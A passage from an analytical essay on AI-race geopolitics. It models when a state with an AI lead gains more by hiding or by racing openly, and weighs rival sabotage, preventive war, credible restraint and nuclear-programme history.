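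Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line and that deterrence doesn't need an exact one. They point out that American generals have suggested a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, because other states may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. Their better argument is that rivals can clarify the line as they go, using minor sabotage to warn the leader that it has gone too far while it still has time to stop.

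Defenders of MAIM argue that the race itself creates the danger of a hasty attack, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a public policy of sabotage could still make leaders on both sides quicker to expect an attack.

On targets, they point out that frontier AI needs enormous data centres, which are hard to hide or bury. But a partial attack would achieve little. By the same AI Futures Project estimate, destroying half of a leader's computing power would slow its research by a factor of only 1.7. RAND's criticism is therefore strong against bombing but weaker against a cyberattack that spoils training runs at many sites at once, though the leader could usually repair that damage sooner.

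Once conversion has begun, an attack gets harder the longer rivals wait. A leader that starts with 100 robot factories and doubles the number every year has 800 after three years. Rivals who can't agree on a response early may later have too many targets to hit.

Rivals may also fail to see an emergency. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly regard the AI competition as gradual and don't currently expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. Hendrycks and Khoja think Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones. Both could be right, since analysts' warnings can take a long time to change government policy.

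Some of the critics would rather make attacks less useful. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to deter conflict without disrupting its progress. Mazarr would combine resilience with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. Spare capacity and scattered sites would lengthen the last stage of a rival's reaction, because the rival could act without slowing the leader much.

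### Plausible reaction times

The times below run from the first clear sign of a lead or a build-out, except those for military strikes, which run from firm identification of the site.

| Response | Plausible reaction time | Longest stage | Measured or guessed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a model that is on sale | 3 to 14 months | Acting: training an equally good model | Measured by Epoch AI, from public releases |
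| Copying an industrial base | 3 to 10 years | Acting: building the factories and their suppliers | Guess, based on current construction times |
| Stealing a model | Days if the thief already has access; otherwise several months to 2 years | Acting: getting into the network | Guess |
| Restriction by the leader's own government | 3 days to several months | Judging | Three days is measured, in one case about a safety flaw; the rest is a guess |
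| Foreign embargo on chips | 1 to 3 years | Taking effect | Guess |
| Sabotage | Weeks to a year | Judging | Guess |
| Military strike | 6 months to 16 years | Deciding | Measured in two nuclear cases; a guess for AI |
| Negotiated limits | 1 to 6 years | Deciding: agreeing terms | About six years is measured, for Fordow; the rest is a guess |

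## When does racing openly gain more than hiding?

Racing openly is better when rivals need at least as long to respond as the lead would have lasted anyway. If rivals can respond sooner, the leader usually gains most by hiding for a while and then racing. The simple model below illustrates when to switch. It is not a published result, and it covers only industrial capacity.

### The model

The model uses the doubling time T, the speed tax k, the lead lifetime A and the reaction time R, with all times in months. It has four rules.

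1. The leader's capacity doubles every T months in the open and every kT months in hiding.
2. Rivals notice an open build-out as soon as it starts and never notice a hidden one.
3. R months after they notice, rivals match the leader's growth, perhaps because they have stolen its AI or finished a crash programme. They don't attack.
4. After A months, rivals have equally good AI of their own and match the leader's growth even if they noticed nothing.

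The leader gains on its rivals until they match its growth. After that it keeps its advantage but can't add to it.

If rivals' response time R is at least as long as the lead A, the lead will have expired by the time they respond, so their response makes no difference. The leader should then race openly from the start and gain A/T doublings, because an open month produces k times as many doublings as a hidden one.

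If rivals would respond before the lead expires (R < A), racing openly gains only R/T doublings before they do, while hiding until the lead expires gains A/(kT). Racing therefore gains more than permanent hiding only when k is greater than A/R. For example, if the lead lasts four times as long as rivals take to respond, racing gains more only if hiding slows the leader more than fourfold.

The leader can also combine hiding and racing. While more than R months of the lead remain, the leader can hide for another month and still race openly for a full R months afterwards. Once fewer than R months remain, each extra month of hiding replaces a month of open racing. The best plan is therefore to hide for A − R months and then race, which gains (A − R)/(kT) + R/T doublings. The rivals' response then takes effect just as the lead expires, so it doesn't reduce the leader's gain.

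### Worked cases

The table uses a doubling time of 12 months, close to the estimates for a fully automated economy, and a speed tax of 3, the middle of the guesses for hidden industrial sites. Each figure is the factor by which the leader's capacity grows while its rivals' capacity stays the same.

| Lead lasts | Rivals respond after | Race at once | Hide throughout | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
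| 24 months | 9 months | 1.68 | 1.59 | 2.24 (hide for 15 months, then race) |
| 24 months | 3 months | 1.19 | 1.59 | 1.78 (hide for 21 months, then race) |
| 6 months | 9 months | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.41 (race at once) |
| 4 months | 4 months or more | 1.26 | 1.08 | 1.26 (race at once) |

Racing openly gains more than hiding if rivals are slow enough to respond. With a two-year lead and a speed tax of 3, racing and permanent hiding gain the same amount if rivals take eight months to respond. At nine months racing is slightly better, but this depends on the speed tax, which nobody has measured. With a tax of 2, permanent hiding would double the leader's capacity and beat racing, while with a tax of 4 it would multiply capacity by only 1.41.

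Hiding first and racing later is less sensitive to the speed tax. In the nine-month case, it multiplies capacity by 2.59 with a tax of 2 and by 2.09 with a tax of 4. It gains more than either simpler plan at both tax levels.

### How much a longer lead is worth

Binder writes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. The model gives the same figure if rivals take at least two years to respond. If they respond after nine months, the leader can reach at most 2.24 times.

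Once a lead exceeds the rivals' reaction time, each extra month helps less because the leader has to spend it in hiding. With a speed tax of 3, the leader needs three more years of lead to double its capacity once more. A four-year lead against rivals who respond in nine months multiplies capacity by 3.56, compared with 16 if nobody responds.

A short lead doesn't achieve much, whether a country races openly or hides. In early 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months on average. A country with a quarter of world output that used a four-month lead perfectly would raise its share to about 30%, even if its whole economy grew at the new rate. To multiply its capacity tenfold in that time, it would need a doubling time of about five weeks. With a two-year lead and rivals who respond in nine months, it could raise its share to about 43%.

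In the model, the lead lasts equally long whatever the leader does, which is probably wrong. Patell and Guest mention that a small initial lead in AI might compound into a much larger one. An open leader could speed up this compounding by spending its sales revenue on more chips. Hiding the AI system makes it harder to copy, which could also lengthen the lead. If secrecy extended a 24-month lead to 30 months, hiding throughout would then multiply capacity by 1.78, more than an open race stopped after nine months.

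### Slow starts

A new industry probably won't double every 12 months from the start. Counting work instead of doublings is one way to allow for this. With a speed tax of 3, three hidden months yield as much work as one open month. In the case with a 24-month lead and a nine-month reaction, racing yields nine open months' worth of work, hiding throughout yields eight, and hiding first yields 14. This ranking holds for any growth curve, provided secrecy slows all the work equally.

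All three plans gain little if the first doubling takes four years, as Binder expects for electricity. Racing then multiplies capacity by 1.14, hiding by 1.12 and the combined plan by 1.22. If a leader needs a year of open work before its first robot factory can produce anything, only the combined plan gets the factory running before the lead expires.

Slow construction holds back rivals too. Suppose they need two years to build their own robot factories once they have the AI. They then match the leader's growth 33 months after noticing the lead, instead of nine. If they never notice, they match it after 48 months instead of 24. If the leader's doubling time is 12 months, racing multiplies its capacity by 6.7, hiding throughout by 2.5, and hiding for 15 months before racing by 9.0. Racing beats permanent hiding if the speed tax is more than about 1.5. Secrecy is therefore less important for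 a leader whose rivals can copy its AI quickly but need years to build factories.

### When to stop hiding

A leader rarely knows how long its lead will last or how fast rivals will react. Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models gives a range of four to fourteen months for the lead. If rivals need nine months to respond, the ideal hiding period is zero for the shortest lead in that range and five months for the longest.

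Switching too late is usually worse than switching too early. A leader that starts racing a month early loses a month of hidden growth, or 1/(kT) doublings. If it starts a month late, it loses the extra growth it would have gained by racing openly that month, or (k − 1)/(kT) doublings. With a speed tax of k = 3, switching late loses twice as many doublings as switching early by the same amount of time.

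The leader gets the most doublings on average if it starts racing once there is a 1/k chance that the ideal date has passed. For example, suppose the lead is equally likely to last any time between 12 and 36 months and rivals take nine months to respond. The ideal date then lies somewhere between month 3 and month 27. With a speed tax of 3, the leader should start racing in month 11, not at the midpoint, month 15. (This rule applies only if the leader is sure to switch before its lead expires.)

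Switching early is more attractive when the speed tax is high and pointless when it is close to 1. The tax differs between kinds of work. A leader could do 15 months of research and weapon design in uninspected data centres at almost full speed, then build openly for nine months. In practice, this may be the strongest argument for hiding first.

### Getting caught

In the model, the risk that a hidden programme will be discovered is not a reason to race openly from the start, because a leader caught after six months can begin racing openly that day. It then has the same nine months before rivals respond as it would have had at the beginning, and it keeps what it built while hidden.

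This changes if rivals react faster to a secret programme than to an open one. They may take the secrecy as evidence of hostile plans and spend less time deciding what to do. Each month of reaction time lost cancels the growth from k months of hiding, where k is the speed tax. Suppose rivals would take nine months to react to an open programme but only six to react to a secret one they discover. A leader with a speed tax of 3 must then stay hidden for at least nine months to gain as much as it would by racing openly from the start.

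A leader that reveals its programme after a long period of hiding may face the same suspicion, but a 24-month lead can outweigh a lot of it. Even if rivals responded in three months instead of nine, hiding for 21 months and then racing would multiply capacity by 1.78, compared with 1.68 for a leader that had been open from the start and got the full nine months. But rivals could do more than respond faster. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a rivalry in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Rivals that turned to sabotage could destroy the leader's capacity as well as match it.

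### Weapons that matter only when they work

In the model, every extra factory helps the leader. But some weapons are of little use until the leader has enough of them, and then they could be very valuable. For example, if a missile shield needs 100,000 interceptors, 50,000 don't give half the protection when the missiles that get through can still destroy the leader's cities.

For a weapon like this, the leader needs to know whether it can finish in time. Pimpale estimated that an attack on an opponent's nuclear forces would take two to five years of work. A leader racing openly can complete the two-year version only if its lead lasts two years and rivals take two years to respond. If they respond in nine months and the speed tax is 3, a leader that starts in hiding needs a lead of four and a half years. It would spend 45 months in hiding to do 15 months' worth of open work, then finish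 with nine months in the open.

A leader could need much less time if the decisive step is a piece of software. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the arrival of AGI as such a step, assuming that the first state to get AGI will dominate the second in every domain if it can control the technology. On that assumption, a four-month lead might be decisive, and its effect on factory output would hardly matter. But this conclusion depends largely on the assumption of dominance, which takes for granted that the opponent couldn't retaliate.

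### What published models say about disclosure

Economists and political scientists have modelled secrecy in technology races, mostly without accounting for how much hiding slows the leader down. They study what rivals do with information, which the simple model reduces to a single delay.

*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) studies two firms competing to develop a product. Each can use an old method or look for a faster one. Suppose the old method takes four years on average, finding the new one takes two, and using it takes one more. At first, both firms do best to look for the new method. If one finds it and the other knows, the laggard should switch to the old method, because its rival will probably finish soon. Switching gives the laggard a 20% chance of winning, while continuing to search gives it about 17%.

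A firm that conceals its discovery can keep its rival searching for too long. In this example, the benefit is only about three percentage points, all of it from denying the rival information. Kim and Poggi find that firms conceal discoveries when the prize is very large and the law is likely to let them keep using a secret method even if someone else later patents it. Otherwise, they may prefer to patent the method and sell licences.

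The prize in an AI race could be enormous, which is a reason to conceal progress. But a state that hides factories loses speed, while the firms in Kim and Poggi's model can develop their product just as fast in secret. Their result therefore applies better to AI research inside existing data centres than to the construction of new factories.

The timing of a discovery can also matter. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), firms don't know how hard the problem is and can hide a partial success. Rivals can benefit from that success only if it comes early in the competition. The paper also lists reasons earlier researchers gave for disclosing, such as showing strength and persuading cautious competitors to drop out. An AI leader might hope its rivals would drop out too, but a state that feels threatened can't leave a military competition as easily as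 a company can leave a market.

#### When rivals know how far behind they are

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines how information affects safety. In its model, two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each has a given research capability and decides how much effort to spend on safety, and more effort on safety lowers its chance of winning. The winner then uses the technology, and if it has neglected safety, it may cause a disaster that hurts both states equally.

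The model includes *decisiveness*, a measure of how reliably the better-performing state wins. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a great deal and cutting corners on safety gains little, but when it is high, a small improvement in performance can settle the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races where each state knows only its own capability with races where both capabilities are public.

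In the extreme case, where the better performer always wins and both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by *enmity*, a measure of how much a state minds losing. The safety level is capped at 1, which means no risk. With enmity at 0.9, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of one-third, so it has a two-thirds chance of causing a disaster if it wins. A leader that is 0.9 ahead takes no risk.

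Publishing the size of the gap therefore makes a close race more dangerous and an uneven one safer. If states know only their own capabilities, the weaker ones take the greatest risks because they suspect they are behind. Overall, Emery-Xu and colleagues find public information safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. In their main numerical example, the two are equally risky when decisiveness is about 6. At that level, a state with a performance lead of 0.3 wins about 86% of the time.

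The space race is an example of public information in a close contest. President Eisenhower made speed a priority for the American satellite programme only after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The first American satellite followed within four months. The United States could respond that quickly because it already had a programme, as AI rivals probably would too.

The results suggest that a leader with a small advantage has an extra reason to hide it, since revealing it would gain the leader little industrial capacity and might push its rival into reckless development. A leader with a large advantage may make everyone safer by disclosing it. But the states in this model don't choose whether to disclose, and Emery-Xu and colleagues measure the risk of disaster, not the leader's gain. Lead time is also an imperfect measure of the capability gap, because a few months may be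 a small gap during ordinary progress and a huge one during an intelligence explosion.

How the laggard behaves depends on its relations with the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy risky technology. In its model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable waits to deploy the technology until it has caught up. This is some evidence that not every rival will gamble as soon as it learns it is behind.

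*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) finds that releasing AI publicly leads to a race in which everyone must keep advancing to hold their position, while a temporary gap in capability improves overall welfare. This supports delaying release for a time. However, the capability values in the paper's model came from a panel of language models that judged benchmark results, so the finding depends on how accurate those judgements are.

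#### Seeing a rival stop

Hiding has another disadvantage that the doubling model leaves out. If the leader later offers to slow down in exchange for its rivals doing the same, the rivals have to be able to see that it has slowed down, and hiding makes that harder.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem with two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each firm can permanently stop advancing and keep earning money from the technology it already has. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain level of technology, because each knows that the other will follow if it stops.

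When a firm stops first and its rival is slow to find out, the firm loses ground while the rival continues, and the risk of disaster keeps growing. If the average delay is too long, stopping first is never worthwhile, and both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Faster detection usually helps, but Fudenberg and Koh find an exception when firms are moderately confident that their rivals are rational, because each may then wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

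*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a related conclusion about states. In its basic model, two countries choose between normal and accelerated development, and both accelerate if the expected benefit of getting ahead exceeds the shared risk. Cooperation becomes easier when the countries meet repeatedly and can punish each other for accelerating, but only if each can detect what the other is doing. A concealed programme would therefore put that cooperation at risk. The model can't show when hiding gains more than racing openly, because it has no option to hide and gives both countries the same information about the benefits and risks.

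A leader could also ask the laggard not to pursue one kind of technology and share other technical discoveries in return, as in *The IAEA Solution*. When the rewards for being ahead are high, this works only for some sizes of gap between them. The leader would have to reveal part of its lead to make the offer, but it could do so without starting an industrial race.

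## Would revealing a lead deter rivals or provoke an attack?

In the doubling model, rivals never attack, but a real attack could harm the leader much more than losing a few doublings would. Revealing a lead might persuade rivals to back down, or it might prompt them to attack while they still have a chance. Their response depends largely on how quickly they expect their position to worsen and on what they think the leader would do with its power.

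### What a leader gains by showing its strength

A military advantage can't deter rivals or win concessions from them if they don't know about it, but once they learn of it, they can look for a way to counter it. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) examines this problem for *clandestine capabilities*, which are military advantages that work only while they stay secret.

In the 1960s, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. According to Green and Long's earlier article, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), American leaders hid this ability because they feared the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. A spy ring then told the Soviets, who found countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover some of its tracking ability. While the secret lasted, the Americans had a large advantage in a possible war but could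 not use it to influence Soviet decisions.

Green and Long find that states reveal a capability more readily if they could replace it and doubt that the adversary could counter it. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration disclosed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence conversations. The disclosure showed that the Soviets had lied about the incident. The United States gave up little by disclosing this, because it had other ways to listen and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change to their procedures.

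By these criteria, an AI leader should hide the software flaws its AI has found in enemy networks, since the enemy could repair them within days. It can be more open about its factories, which work just as well when rivals know about them. But rivals can still counter a factory by bombing it.

*Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a study by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, identifies three situations in which a state would reveal a secret weapon during a crisis: when disclosure can replace direct military action, when it can reduce the risks of brinkmanship, and when it can make up for weakness on the battlefield. A state with excellent AI but few weapons might be tempted to reveal its lead for the third reason. But if it has only just begun conversion, it would be advertising strength it doesn't yet have.

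Rivals also have to understand what they see. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work, Holmes (2020) recalls that Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles on deck, while the better American ships looked weaker because they kept theirs inside the hull. Similarly, a data centre looks unimpressive from outside, while a field of finished drones would look formidable.

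### Showing only part of the lead

A leader can reveal some of its capabilities and hide the rest. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) suggests five questions for deciding what to reveal: how much the capability matters to the competitor, how the competitor's bureaucracy would respond, how quickly the competitor could find a counter, how much effort that would take, and how soon the revealing state could take its own next step.

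On the last question, a leader whose AI is improving quickly has an advantage. The leader could reveal last year's drone, let rivals spend years on a defence against it, and have a better drone by the time they finish.

Green and Long describe how, in the 1980s, the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft technology worked while feeding them false information about how it worked. In 1988, the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth aircraft. Holmes also recommends showing what a weapon can do while hiding the technical details. He adds that crews who can't practise with a secret weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly, which is a military drawback of secrecy separate from slower construction.

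Mahnken goes further and suggests hinting at capabilities that don't exist. He also thinks it might help the United States if its competitors worried about their nuclear forces, because they would then spend less on conventional ones. Both ideas are dangerous for an AI leader. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack instead of building more submarines. If the leader had exaggerated its lead, it would face that attack without the strength it had claimed.

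### Why an open rise can lead to war

States can go to war even when neither is hiding anything. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) starts from the observation that war is wasteful. Suppose two states compete for a prize worth 1 each year, and each values next year's prize at 0.9 of this year's, so holding it forever is worth 10. A war costs each side 1, and the winner keeps the prize for good. If each has a 50% chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to each, so both would do better to split the prize equally and get 5.

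As long as the odds of winning a war stay the same and both sides know them, there is always a way to divide what is in dispute that both prefer to fighting. Revealing one's true strength can therefore prevent a war that would otherwise start because the two sides disagree about who would win.

The problem arises when the odds are about to change. Suppose one state is converting an AI lead, and its rival's chance of victory will fall from 50% to 20% next year. The rival can still get 4 by fighting today. To prevent a war, the leader can offer the rival all of this year's prize and a large share of later ones. But next year the leader could get 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 by fighting, so it can't credibly promise to accept less than 7. That leaves at most 3 for the rival from next year on.

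| | Rival's chance falls to 20% | Rival's chance falls to 47% |
|---|---|---|
| Rival fights now | 4 | 4 |
| Leader could get by fighting next year | 7 | 4.3 |
| Most the leader can promise from next year | 3 | 5.7 |
| Most the rival can get by waiting | 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 | About 6 |

The rival attacks in the first case and waits in the second. These figures assume the leader offers as much as it credibly can. If the rival expects to get only what it could win by fighting next year, waiting is worth 1.9 after the large fall and 4.33 after the small one, so it makes the same choices.

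Powell's general condition for a breakdown is δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]. M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining states can each secure by fighting, B is the value of the whole prize, and δ is the discount factor, here 0.9. The left side is how much the rising state's position improves from one year to the next, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. After the large fall, the left side is 0.9 × 7 − 4 = 2.3 and the right side is 10 − 8 = 2.

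Slow conversion therefore lowers the risk of war even if the rival watches the whole build-out. A 30-point fall spread evenly over ten years is only three points a year, which is small enough for the leader to keep the peace each year.

Suppose that two states start with equal capacity and that each one's chance of victory equals its share of their combined capacity. If the leader doubles its capacity every six months, it has four times as much as the rival after a year, and the rival's chance falls to 20%. If the leader doubles every 18 months, the rival's chance after a year is about 39%. With the payoffs above, a leader that makes the most generous credible offers can double as often as every seven months without provoking a war. A leader that later concedes only what it must has to take about two and a half years per doubling. A leader could thus gain some safety by sharing more of its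 gains instead of growing more slowly.

Openness doesn't remove this danger. Powell gives the example of Britain before the Second World War. The British were very unsure about Hitler's aims and made a series of concessions, but they became more willing to fight as they learned more. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he saw no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the East.

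Powell also describes a slower route to war, in which deterring an opponent year after year costs more than the expected cost of removing the threat. In the example, an even split is worth 5 to the rival and fighting is worth 4. If keeping up with the leader's weapons cost the rival more than 0.1 a year, and victory would end that expense, the rival would do better to fight. A decade-long open build-out could give the rival this reason to fight even if its odds of winning hardly changed.

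However, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, call Powell's kind of explanation incomplete because it doesn't specify how a costly war would solve the problem. The objection matters for AI because a rival that destroyed a few data centres would leave the leader with its researchers and probably with copies of its models. The numbers above are based on the assumption that the winner takes everything for good. If an attack would delay the leader by only a year, it is worth much less to the rival.

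### When rivals suspect a hidden programme

Rivals may attack on suspicion even if the leader hides its conversion. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that can choose to arm and a rival that may or may not detect it. If the rival always detects arming in time, the threat of an attack deters the state, and there is peace. If the rival can miss the signs, the state is tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

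In Debs and Monteiro's model, the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely the rival is to attack a state that isn't arming. They illustrate this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

With Powell's payoffs, a small suspicion of a hidden programme might be enough to justify an attack. Attacking now is worth 4 to the rival, while an equal split is worth 5 if the other state isn't arming. If the other state is arming, and the rival's chance of victory will fall to 20%, the rival gets half of this year's prize and later only what it could win by fighting, for a total of 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. The rival should therefore attack if it thinks the chance of a hidden programme is more than about 28%.

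This is a problem for the plan that did best in the doubling model, which was to hide for a while and then race. Rivals can do the same calculation, and if they know that a state with an AI lead gains most by starting in secret, a year without visible activity is not very reassuring. A state with no secret programme may then want to open its sites to inspection, even at the risk of exposing some of its technology.

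Sarah Kreps argues for a different solution in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She thinks a faster, more transparent race might be safer because the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure of each other's abilities and intentions. Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed is dangerous because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's proposal would help prevent attacks based on false suspicion, but it could make Powell's problem worse, since a faster race shifts more power each year and transparency lets the declining state anticipate the shift.

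### How likely is an attack over AI?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out variables that affect the pressure for preventive war and consider how they apply to AGI. Using three scenarios, they conclude that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

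The second finding means that the leader might be the attacker, because it expects its position to worsen as its lead expires. With the same payoffs as before, if a leader's chance of victory will fall from 80% to 50% when its rivals catch up, it gets 7 by fighting now and at most 6.4 by waiting. The gain from fighting now is 0.6, twice that of the rival whose chance was about to fall from 50% to 20%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a leader that has failed to secure a lasting advantage could become dangerous near the end of its lead.

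#### What leaders believe

A state won't attack to stop something it doesn't expect to happen. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it, which would reduce the risk of preventive war. According to Delaney, influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of language model will scale to superintelligence. A leader that demonstrated its best AI would remove some of this doubt.

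The same paper on the triple risk argues that states might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and that this is especially likely if they could see that the rival's AI was in an intelligence explosion. Discussing RAND's later version of Burdette and Demelash's work, the newsletter Import AI argues that teaching policymakers about powerful AI prepares them for it but may also give them a reason to attack.

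Karl Mueller argues in the Kreps and Brundage collection that a state might attack because it fears an AI-enabled disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible.

#### Whether an attack would work

A scattered AI industry is hard to destroy because, as Mazarr argued, each country has hundreds of targets. Secrecy can undo this protection. Katzke and Futerman (2024) note in *The Manhattan Trap* that extreme security measures would probably concentrate a project in fewer places and make it more vulnerable to a single attack. A leader that moves its best chips to one guarded site to prevent leaks could lose them in one strike if rivals find the site.

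#### What retaliation would cost

In Powell's example, whether a rival attacks depends heavily on the cost of war. If war cost each side 1.2 instead of 1, the rival facing a 30-point fall could get more by waiting than by attacking, provided the leader made its best credible offer. If the leader drove the hardest possible bargain, the cost would have to exceed 4, or 40% of the value of the whole prize, as the cost of a nuclear war surely would.

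James Fearon, also writing in the collection, thinks this restraint will last. He doubts that AGI could enable a reliable first strike or a perfect defence against a well-prepared nuclear power. Such a power, he argues, can use decoys, vary its behaviour and choose other ways to deliver its weapons, while its opponent can't test the whole operation in advance. If he is right, a lead is less threatening to rivals and less useful to the leader.

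Burdette and Demelash's low estimate seems right for open war between nuclear states. But a rival might hope to keep an attack small. Katzke and Futerman consider cyberattacks, conventional strikes and even tactical nuclear weapons, and think the possibility of a non-nuclear attack makes a strike more likely. A rival that expected only limited retaliation would expect war to do it much less damage.

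Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash at one end of the debate and Hendrycks and his co-authors, who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, at the other. The two sides disagree partly about what counts as an attack, since the covert sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect could be common even if war remained very unlikely. For a leader deciding whether to reveal its lead, sabotage is therefore more likely than war, though war would be much worse.

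### Can a leader promise restraint?

A leader might try to reveal its strength and convince its rivals that it won't use that strength to destroy them. Patell and Guest call this *restraint*, which they define as a decision by the United States not to threaten its adversaries' existence even if its AI would make that easy.

They expect two difficulties. The *power shift problem* is that a promise has to hold after the leader becomes much stronger, when penalties that now look large may seem trivial. The *type shift problem* is that the leader's intentions may change, either because a new government takes over or because the same people become more aggressive once domination is within reach.

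States usually make promises believable by attaching a cost to them. Patell and Guest examine four kinds.

| Kind of cost | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | The leader loses its reputation if it breaks a public promise | Domination may be worth more than a reputation |
| Sunk cost | The leader pays now, whatever it does later | An aggressive leader will pay too, since it gains even more from avoiding an attack |
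| Instalments | The leader pays later, whatever it does | The same as for a sunk cost |
| Reducible cost | The leader pays now and recovers the money if it keeps its promise | The deposit may have to be enormous |

The last is the most promising of the four. For example, the leader could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it threatened another country's survival. But states have little experience with such arrangements, and a leader about to dominate the world might not care about losing the assets.

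A stronger approach is for the leader to make domination impossible by building AI that lacks the necessary abilities or refuses to use them against other countries. Patell and Guest call this a *foreclosure guarantee* and explain that it would be hard to provide because developers can't yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably. AI with general research ability could also develop dangerous weapons, even if it had no obvious military purpose, and a restrained system might help build an unrestrained successor.

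Rivals would also have to confirm that the leader had no other advanced AI hidden, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside its territory. A leader that wants credit for restraint therefore has to give up much of its secrecy, and one already caught hiding AI would find it harder to convince them.

Even so, a promise doesn't have to remove all doubt. In the earlier example, a rival attacks only if it sees more than about a 28% chance of a hidden programme that would ruin its position. The same threshold applies to the chance that an open leader will turn on it. If the rival gives the leader a 50% chance of gaining overwhelming power, it attacks only if it sees more than about a 56% chance that the leader would abuse that power. Patell and Guest similarly think several partial measures might together reassure adversaries who are unsure whether domination is possible,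 whether the United States will achieve it and whether it would want to use it. Adversaries who expect to catch up eventually would need the promise to hold only until then.

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why rising states don't calm their rivals by limiting their own future power. States have done this by creating demilitarised zones and abandoning weapons programmes. An AI leader could similarly agree to build more slowly or not to build the factories that rivals fear most. In Powell's terms, this reduces the shift in power, so rivals need less trust in what the leader will want later. But the leader would give up some of the speed that made racing attractive.

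### Does racing make the leader safer?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions of people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, China and Russia should see an American project as a threat to their existence and consider attacking it.

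They think the United States could avoid this danger in only three cases. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no reason to race them. It might keep the project secret, which they consider unlikely because rivals can watch its energy use, supply chains and researchers. Or its rivals might think they could still win, which requires a race so close that it leaves no time for safety.

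If rivals can steal the technology by spying, the United States won't stay ahead for long, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack. This is a good argument against expecting both a large lead and calm rivals. It is less convincing against a modest lead, because Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends on rivals believing that the winner would be all-powerful. The war game they cite, in which states that had fallen behind regularly turned to military conflict, is weak evidence of what real governments would do.

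*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that solving the technical problem of controlling AI would not remove the risk of preventive war. An AI that reliably did what its owner wanted might frighten rivals even more than an unreliable one.

Katzke and Futerman prefer mutual restraint and describe the choice as a *trust dilemma*. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. This threshold depends heavily on the low payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, the chance would have to be more than one in two, and if it were above 10, a state should race whatever the other does.

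*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the winner will dominate, which leads it to a less hopeful conclusion. In its model, a catastrophe would hurt both states whichever of them caused it, so a larger catastrophe doesn't make either more willing to wait. It widens the range of conditions in which they race even though the expected result is bad for them. Inspection slows the race during development but can make it less stable near the end, when a state might try to break out and finish first.

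## What happened when states hid or rushed their weapons programmes?

Nuclear programmes are the largest set of past cases in which states had to choose between speed and secrecy. Every state that put speed first got the bomb, and nearly every state that put secrecy first failed to. But the states that hid their programmes were also the easiest for others to stop, so this record is weak evidence about how hiding affects a programme's chances.

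### Four ways to seek a bomb

Narang (2022), in *Seeking the Bomb*, examines 29 states that explored or pursued nuclear weapons, and sorts their programmes into four strategies.

- *Hedging*: the state acquires much of what it would need for a bomb but stops short of making one. Japan has done this since 1954, in case the United States ever stops protecting it.
- *Sprinting*: the state builds a bomb as fast as it can.
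- *Sheltered pursuit*: the state builds a bomb while a major power tolerates the programme and shields it from everyone else.
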